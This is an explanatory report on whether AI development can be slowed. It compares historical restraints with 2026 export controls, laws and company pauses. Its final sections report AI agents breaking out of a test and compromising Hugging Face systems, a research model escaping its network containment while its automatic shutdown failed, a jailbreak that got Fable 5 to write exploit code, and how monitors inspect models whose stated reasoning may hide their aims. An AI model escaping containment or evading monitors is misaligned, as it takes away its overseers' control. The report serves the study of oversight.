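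*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) examines how people argue that AI will surpass human intellect. The argument usually starts from the exponential improvement of computer chips, treats it as one case of a general law of technological progress, and extends that law into the future. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge said that the outcome was more certain than the process that would produce it.

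The usual objection is that growth levels off, following an S-shaped curve. On the standard S-curve, a technology's growth rate is r(1 − x/K), where r is the initial rate, x is the technology's current level and K is its ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, it still grows at 90% of the initial rate, so early data are little help in estimating the ceiling. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that single technologies level off, but argues that a new one always takes over and keeps the total growing exponentially.

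Both kinds of curve have produced bad forecasts. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal production and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a leading advocate of S-curves, expected internet use to settle at about 72%, but it is now around 92% in the United States. Fisher and Severini also cite economists who doubted that AI could outdo the people it learned from, but the mathematical results of 2026 have shown that it can.

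A more basic problem is that these trends come from periods when hardly anyone tried to stop the technology. They cannot show that interference would fail, though they may be a good guide to what happens without it. Chalmers's version of the argument allows for this by assuming no deliberate prevention.

In 1993, Vinge argued that superhuman machines would be so valuable that people would do whatever it took to build them first. Fisher and Severini reply that believing this helps make it true, because a company or government that thinks AI is coming regardless has a strong reason to hurry. They are right that belief matters, but a competitor may also hurry simply because the technology is valuable. Past cases give some idea of when people have held back despite that incentive.

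### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces the first alarm to 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Paul Berg at Stanford, described a plan to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Another biologist telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

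By 1974 the method had become much easier. That July, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria or other cells. The halt lasted about seven months, until about 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume the work under strict rules.

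Nobody inspected laboratories during the recombinant DNA halt, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed". In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued lasting rules, which required anything from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and showers on exit. The NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke the rules.

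Compliance with limits on gene cloning weakened once researchers were competing to make a product. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. Both named inventors had signed Berg's letter calling for the moratorium. One of them, Herbert Boyer, co-founded Genentech in 1976 and joined a race to produce insulin. In early 1977 a rival group at Boyer's own university cloned a rat insulin gene using material that the NIH had not yet certified. The group kept working with the clones after discovering the breach and only later destroyed them. Genentech avoided the strictest rules by building an artificial gene.

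In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg judges that the scientists who thought recombinant DNA experiments were harmless were right, since hundreds of millions of these experiments have caused no documented harm to public health. Delaying the research for seven months was a small sacrifice to guard against a danger that turned out to be small, but a delay of decades would have deprived patients of insulin and vaccines. Berg also doubts that the Asilomar model would work for later disputes, which often involve economic self-interest or irreconcilable values.

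One of those disputes is over heritable gene editing, which changes DNA that a child will pass on. *Trust in Science* notes that some of the scientists behind the 1974 call also urged a voluntary ban on such editing. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from edited embryos, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Many countries also ban cloning to produce a baby, and no one has produced credible evidence of having done it. These limits have mostly held for far longer than seven months, but few parents have a strong reason to break them, since couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually screen embryos instead.

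### The missile treaty and its inspectors

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017).

Inspectors watched the destruction and checked the sites that each country had declared. Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, or 185 in all. American teams carried out 540 inspections of all kinds in 13 years, and the other parties carried out 311. The American ambassador Steven Steiner gave these totals in a speech reprinted in International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections*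 (2001). Each country also kept a permanent team at one of the other's missile plants, in Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

The inspections ended in 2001, and the treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew. It had accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. More years of inspections might not have prevented this, because inspectors could make short-notice visits only to designated sites, and a country can test a new missile elsewhere.

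Still, the treaty removed a whole class of weapons for decades, and two hostile governments let each other's officers into some of their most secret bases to achieve it. They gave up less than one might infer from the numbers, because the treaty did not cover missiles launched from aircraft and ships and allowed both countries to reuse the warheads, so each could still deter the other.

### Replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

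The Montreal Protocol restrained a profitable industry. In 1987, 31 countries signed the agreement to halve chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. CFCs were used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays and clean electronics. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that all 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers made in the United States that year used them.

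Governments later tightened the cuts and extended them to nearly 100 substances. All 198 parties have ratified the protocol and have phased out 99% of the substances that deplete ozone, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). The ozone layer is recovering. The parties report their figures every year, license trade in these substances and follow fixed timetables, as UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol* explains. Richer countries pay the extra costs that poorer countries face.

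The chemical industry's change of position helped restrict CFCs. Companies first opposed a binding agreement, then supported it and raced to sell the replacements (Falkner, 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*). DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that with the right incentives it could supply alternatives in volume within about five years. Maxwell and Briscoe, in *There's money in the air*, argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that international rules offered DuPont a better market.

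Megumi Seki, an official at the Montreal Protocol's secretariat, said of the treaty, "If the alternatives didn't exist, then it wouldn't have worked" (Mongabay, *Ever evolving Montreal Protocol a model for environmental treaties*, 2021). AI has no equivalent alternative. A new refrigerant could cool food without destroying ozone, but a frontier model's general ability makes it both useful and potentially dangerous. Specialised systems can replace it for some purposes, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, but not for an employer who wants an agent that can take on any office task.

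### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It took effect in March 1975 and has 188 parties, according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025). The convention has no provisions for verification, partly because biological weapons programmes are hard to identify.

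The Soviet Union helped to launch the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly broke it for most of its first two decades. It expanded its own weapons programme, much of it under cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

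Imperiale and Casadevall point out that no country is documented to have attacked another with biological weapons since the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. The convention probably helped by making these weapons disreputable. But germs are slow to act, difficult to aim, and can infect the attacker's own population, so most governments gave up little by renouncing them.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most worrying precedent for an agreement on AI. The same equipment can produce vaccines or weapons, so a satellite photograph of the building doesn't show which one people are making inside. A photograph of a data centre doesn't show what people are using it for either, which is why the treaty proposals for AI include inspectors or monitoring devices on site.

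### How AI compares

| | Commercial value | Actors | Visibility | Substitutes | Agreement about the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Little in 1974, large soon after | A small field, mostly with public money | Low, but scientists published results | Other experiments | Disputed, though leaders of the field were worried |
| Missile treaty | None | Two countries at first | High | Missiles on aircraft and ships | Strong |
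| Montreal Protocol | Large, but profits were falling | Few large producers, many users | Fairly high | New chemicals within years | Strong by the late 1980s |
| Biological weapons | None as weapons | Almost every country | Low | Other weapons | Strong |
| Frontier AI | Very large and growing | Few leaders, many followers | High for large data centres, low for methods | Only for some uses | Weak |

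AI differs most from earlier restrained technologies in its commercial value. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, writes that the AI industry's capital spending could reach $9 trillion over five years. Investors on that scale will lobby hard against a halt. Governments restricted CFCs even though they were profitable, but CFC makers had other products to sell.

The number of actors looks more favourable. Ferguson, a historian who wants an arms-control agreement on AI, counts two superpowers in the race and about five companies, perhaps only two and at most a dozen. The Montreal Protocol has many more parties. However, an expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing AI could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties, because companies as well as countries would have to agree. The number of actors would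 also grow as better methods made powerful models cheaper to train.

Views on the danger of AI may be easier to change than the economics. Scientists could measure the loss of ozone, but the worst fears about AI concern systems that do not exist yet, and AI researchers disagree about whether progress should slow down. A serious accident could shift opinion quickly. Ferguson notes that after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, every American nuclear utility joined an industry safety body. The utilities accepted closer scrutiny but kept their reactors running, which suggests that an AI accident might lead to stricter oversight sooner than to a pause.

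### Two readings of the record

The Montreal Protocol is a clear counterexample to the claim that nobody can ever stop a technology. Rivals accepted intrusive inspections under the missile treaty, and competing scientists stopped work without inspections during the 1974 moratorium. People who dismiss a slowdown of AI as impossible therefore need an argument specific to AI.

None of the successes above required anyone to give up a technology that was as profitable as AI, had as many uses and lacked a good substitute. The moratorium covered two kinds of experiment for seven months, and even the narrower rules that followed came under strain when companies began racing to make insulin. On this reading, history supports temporary or narrow limits on AI much better than a long halt.

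It is harder to judge how often restraint works, because people usually choose examples after they know the outcome. If 20 of 100 serious attempts to restrain a technology had succeeded, one writer could accurately describe four successes and another four failures, and readers of either would not learn that the success rate was 20%. The four main cases here are famous and well documented, so they are not a representative sample either. Adding the prohibition of alcohol in the United States and the long campaign against narcotics would make restraint look much weaker where demand is strong.

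Even with a complete list of attempts, governments' success rate at restraining technologies would be too optimistic a guide to AI. Governments tend to attempt restraint where they expect to give up little, and restraining AI would mean giving up a lot. On the other hand, some projects end quietly when an engineer, a funder or an official decides that they are too dangerous. Historians may never hear of these projects, and leaving them out makes restraint look rarer than it is.

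Whether an attempt at restraint succeeded can also depend on what it was meant to achieve. The Biological Weapons Convention succeeded if the aim was to prevent biological attacks between countries, but failed if it was to stop every member from developing the weapons. For AI, stopping development may matter more than preventing attacks. If a secretly built superintelligence could escape its makers' control, a government could cause a catastrophe by building one, even if it never intended to use it as a weapon.

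## What government controls on AI have done so far

Governments have been restricting AI since 2022, so evidence about the effects of such controls no longer comes only from other technologies. American officials have limited chip sales to China, forced a company to withdraw two models and begun reviewing others before release. The European Union and California have passed laws on frontier models, and American towns have voted against data centres. Each measure gives some evidence of what happens when a government intervenes, but the effects are hard to judge, mainly because nobody can observe how AI would have developed otherwise.

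### Chip exports to China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and it would normally refuse to grant one. It also restricted sales of the equipment used to make such chips. The rules have changed repeatedly since then.

| Date | Change in the American rules | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips that both compute fast and exchange data fast with other chips | Nvidia slowed the connections and sold China the A800 and H800 |
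| October 2023 | Licences for fast chips whatever their connections | Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20 |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule, with caps on chip exports to many countries | A new administration rescinded it in May |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | The government reversed course in July |
| December 2025 | President Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which is much stronger than the H20 | The Commerce Department set conditions in January 2026 |

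US export rules never completely cut China off from advanced AI chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China under the 2022 rule until the 2023 rule banned those sales.

Chips also reached China illegally. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. By Barnett's figures, that is enough to train a frontier model, although the chips went to many buyers rather than into one cluster. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

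### How far behind Chinese models are

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Open-weight models provide a second measure, because many of the best ones are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that they have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months from METR's data, which means that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. On 3 December, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

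Researchers disagree about whether open models are catching up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* relies on a single index and shows the lag shrinking from almost ten months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks and finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025. It puts open models eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks but only four to six months behind on public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate.

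The apparent gap between US and Chinese AI also depends on how it is measured. A report covered in Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) put the two countries' top models 2.7% apart, though a difference that small on a test can still take months to close. A US government benchmark suggests the gap is widening, judging by the headline of The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. However, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model in five of the benchmark's seven tests.

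### Why the gap does not prove that the controls worked

American companies were already ahead in 2022 and had more money, so they might have kept a lead of several months without export controls. Amazon can buy American chips freely, yet Raschka found that Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Kimi. The comparison is imperfect because Amazon was aiming for a cheap model, but it shows that a shortage of chips is not the only reason for a lag.

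Other factors could hide a real effect of the controls. Distillation, smuggling and the sale of permitted chips all weakened them, and a company can keep training on chips it bought before a rule changed.

The trend in the gap between American and Chinese AI is more informative than its average size. If the controls had slowed China's progress to 80% of America's pace from October 2022, the gap would have grown by about ten months by now. None of the estimates shows steady growth on that scale. The controls may still have stopped China from catching up, or smuggling and distillation may have made up for the missing chips.

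The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. When METR's time horizon was doubling every seven months, a model seven months behind could handle tasks half as long as the leader could. At the recent rate of a doubling every 3.6 months, a model that far behind could handle tasks only about a quarter as long.

The choices of Chinese developers are the best evidence that the controls hurt. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that limits on chipmaking equipment raise China's cost of producing chips in the quantities that frontier models need. Chinese chips also run on less reliable software. Epoch AI therefore expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, and to accept higher costs when Western chips are unavailable.

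Export controls raise costs for Chinese developers but do not necessarily slow AI progress worldwide. While demand for AI chips exceeds supply, a chip that Nvidia cannot sell to China will usually go to another customer. The controls can therefore widen one country's lead without reducing total compute. Some proposals for a slowdown would use such a lead to give the United States time for safety work, but American companies would have to slow down too.

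### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has stopped the release of a frontier model once, for 19 days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered it to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company shut off the models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

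The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses. If so, the withdrawal did little to keep this ability from attackers. But Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and the government had reason to worry about what other bypasses might reveal.

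Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global. He also said such orders do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences. This helps explain how the government could act within days of a release.

The legal basis was much less secure. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The order covered foreigners from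 every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user receives answers but never gets the weights. Since 2009, the department had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if they did not transfer the underlying technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the objection that rivals could use the answers to distil the model. It finds this unconvincing because people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, and the rules do not treat giving a foreigner that version as an export.

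An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts had little time to rule on the legal theory before the models became available again.

### What the withdrawal stopped

Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, though Mythos 5 was at first available only to approved American organisations. To satisfy the government, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic loosened some of its filters when it released new models on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the loosened filters would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often.

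The new models appeared two months after the old ones returned, so the order did not halt development. It did not require Anthropic to stop training, delete the weights or keep its American staff from using the models. Foreign employees lost access, but a second letter on 26 June let them use Mythos 5 again. The company may have slowed a little while some of its researchers went two weeks without their best tool, but no published data would show a delay that small.

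Chinese companies saw an opportunity in the shutdown. *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) describes how it raised doubts abroad about relying on American AI. *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) reports that European and Canadian leaders worried that American rules could cut off their projects without warning. These reports show how people reacted, but 19 days is too short to tell whether many customers switched for good. Customers could also still use Anthropic's older models.

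### Licensing without a licensing law

The withdrawal changed what other companies did. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration cleared a wider release on 8 July, so the request delayed public access by up to two weeks.

Such reviews are officially voluntary. An executive order of 2 June asked for a framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no compulsory licensing, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes. In CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the government approves releases, but the report found that the administration had begun to choose which companies and organisations get early access.

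Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare. He gives the fuller argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. No single step amounts to licensing, but a company that has watched the government shut down a rival's product will find it hard to refuse a request. Conner accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model. He objects to the secrecy, because it could let officials favour a political ally or punish a critic without anyone knowing. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but had still not published it in October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

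Conner's think tank is on the left and opposes the administration on many issues, but the complaint also comes from outside the left. Anthropic wants a law with clear procedures that lets the government block unsafe releases, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June order "arbitrary". "Licensing" fairly describes the pressure on companies, though a company that refused a request could still challenge the government in court.

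Even compulsory reviews of this kind would do little to slow development. Suppose a company finishes a model every three months and the government takes 30 days to review each one. The public gets every model a month late, but the models still arrive three months apart. During each review, the company can use the model to help build the next one. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. That could happen if lost sales left companies with less to spend on research, but a delay of two weeks or a month is unlikely to do that.

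Release controls also stop working once a model's weights are public (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in summer 2026 and decided against it.

### Laws in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act took effect in August 2024 and applies in stages.

| Date | What applies |
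|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as some kinds of social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The European Commission can enforce those duties with fines |
| August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |

The Act's rules on most high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were originally due to apply in August 2026. European lawmakers moved to postpone them to December 2027. The delay affects employers and hospitals but does not change the duties of frontier developers.

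The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, so the Act could stop a release in Europe. The Act does not cap training compute or how fast models improve, and a company could keep developing a model it had withdrawn from the European market.

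California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and mainly requires disclosure. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those earning over $500 million a year must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from their internal use of models, which gives officials some view of development before release. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

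SB 53 lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, and it does not require anyone's approval to train or release a model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars a leading system costs. Both laws take up some staff time and could delay a release if testing finds a problem. But the main American companies have kept releasing stronger models since the laws took effect. This suggests that neither law has slowed development much, though it is weak evidence about their effect on safety.

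### The White House Accord

In September 2026 the Trump administration moved closer to the European and Californian approach, though without a law. On 29 September companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with the president, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the name does not limit the accord to superintelligence.

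Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could discover that a company is taking undisclosed risks, but these steps do not require anyone to delay a model. The deadlines have not passed, so it is too early to know whether the companies will keep their promises.

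### Bills that could halt development

Several proposals in Congress would go further. Transformer compares three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. A fourth bill would ban superintelligence.

| Proposal | What it could halt | What limits it |
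|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Models that the government finds dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | The release of any advanced model that lacks approval | Companies could keep using unreleased models to build new ones |
| SAFE AI Act | Dangerous models, and capability gains above a set rate | A discussion draft; most measures would start after 18 months |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, systems with listed "precursor" traits, and advanced development during a pause | Lawmakers must define the banned traits in advance |

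The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the four designed to control the pace of AI development, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside companies, which could give officials the information they need for such limits. A serious weakness is that most of the law would take effect only 18 months after passage. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double five times in that period, and AI would be handling tasks 32 times as long as when Congress passed the law.

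Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the superintelligence ban in September. The libertarian magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that it would cover systems already in use. A shorter list of traits, however, might miss the system the ban is meant to stop. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. The narrower ban would target the process most likely to speed up AI, but officials would have to decide when ordinary help with programming becomes AI building better AI.

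None of the four is law. President Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). Unless he changes his mind, supporters would probably need enough votes in Congress to override a veto.

### Local votes on data centres

American voters may slow AI for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence. On 3 November 2026, they voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states. Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

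It is too early to see an effect on AI, because the votes concern centres that companies have yet to build. The effect will depend on how many of these projects move elsewhere. If local opposition permanently reduced the world's AI compute by 10%, and compute otherwise doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, compute would reach any given level about four weeks late. With a 50% cut, the delay would be six months. Scattered local refusals would therefore slow AI only slightly unless they spread to most of the places with enough land and electricity.

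Local votes against data centres could affect who leads in AI. A town can stop a data centre within its borders but has no influence over construction in Texas, the Gulf states or China. A refusal also affects every use of the centre, so it may delay a hospital's software as well as the training of a frontier model.

### Contacts between the United States and China

Only an agreement between governments could address the worry that restraint in one country helps another. American and Chinese officials held talks on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that the decision to use nuclear weapons should remain under human control. This commitment covered one dangerous use of AI, but it set no limit on how capable AI could become and included no inspections.

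In early November 2026, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they do not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). That condition allows a mutual limit that both countries could verify, but it rules out most measures that would slow only American companies. A Chinese leader who applied the same condition would reject any measure that slowed only Chinese companies.

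## What company pauses and commitments have done so far

Companies can slow their own work without a law or a treaty. In 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its training twice, and Anthropic delayed training its next model. Before that, the industry's self-restraint was mostly promises about what companies would do later.

### Promises to stop if a model proves dangerous

A conditional commitment is a promise to hold a model back if it has a dangerous ability that the company's safeguards cannot yet contain. The company chooses which abilities to watch, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It tests its models during development, and any model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of company policies.

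Such a promise barely restricts a company until a model reaches the threshold, so the company can make it early without falling behind. Its weakness is that the same company sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the safeguards. The company can also rewrite the policy when keeping it becomes burdensome.

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026, according to Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Under the revised policy, it would delay development if its leaders thought Anthropic was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. The top models are so close that the first condition may rarely hold. Amodei has since added a broader promise. He believes that people can build AI safely, and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part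 2* (2026) that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but nobody outside the company could tell when that condition had been met.

Google's commitment is looser. Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the response to a dangerous model "may" include pausing development.

OpenAI's commitment is the firmest of the three. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level it also needs safeguards during development, and the 2025 text required a halt to development until OpenAI had specified those safeguards. However, OpenAI's leaders can reject its internal safety group's advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. The company may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

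The Critical threshold had its first real test in August 2026, when OpenAI decided its Astra model might have reached it in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. At that level, a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI tightened its safeguards and released GPT-6 Astra the same month. The promise led to extra security and some delay, but OpenAI was free to continue once it judged the safeguards sufficient.

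### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It attributed the pause to the evidence about Astra and to a July incident in which its agents broke out of a test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Separately, it had stopped running its frontier models in research-cluster jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, then restored those jobs one by one. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while staff did smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour. That delay may matter more than the two-week pause, because OpenAI gave no restart date and the delay affected the biggest investment.

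OpenAI used the time to isolate risky jobs from the internet and from each other, and to expand its monitoring. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the run if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The investigators rely partly on the model's written reasoning, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real aims.

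Monitoring also takes compute away from research for as long as it continues. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. If that applied to all of a company's compute, the same chips would do 1/1.2, or 83%, as much research. With compute doubling every six months, as in Gan's model, the company would reach any given level of useful compute about seven weeks late. The real delay should be shorter, because much of the compute goes to work that doesn't need monitoring. The delay would also stay the same length unless monitoring took a growing share of compute.

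### The September halt

The new safeguards failed within five weeks. On 20 September a research model that was supposed to work offline found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown did not work. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

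OpenAI then extended the halt to all training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. In its safety case, the company had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, according to its report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). ChatGPT and the service it sells to software developers kept running, the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

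OpenAI would restart only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and testers had then attacked the system again. It set no date. Work resumed in offline environments on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The wider halt may have been shorter than 11 days, since OpenAI decided on it after stopping the first run and announced it on 25 September. OpenAI abandoned the run in which the model got out, and it planned a new one.

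OpenAI has since described, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would have saved most of the two and a half hours in September, but someone or something still has to notice the problem and give the order. The company also wants safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. A full safety case is a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats this as an aspiration because AI is harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

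Both pauses were reactions to incidents. They show that a leading company can stop its most valuable work at short notice, even in a close race. They are much weaker evidence that a company would stop for months, or before an incident. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again.

### Anthropic's wait and delay

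In November, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that it could get longer, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

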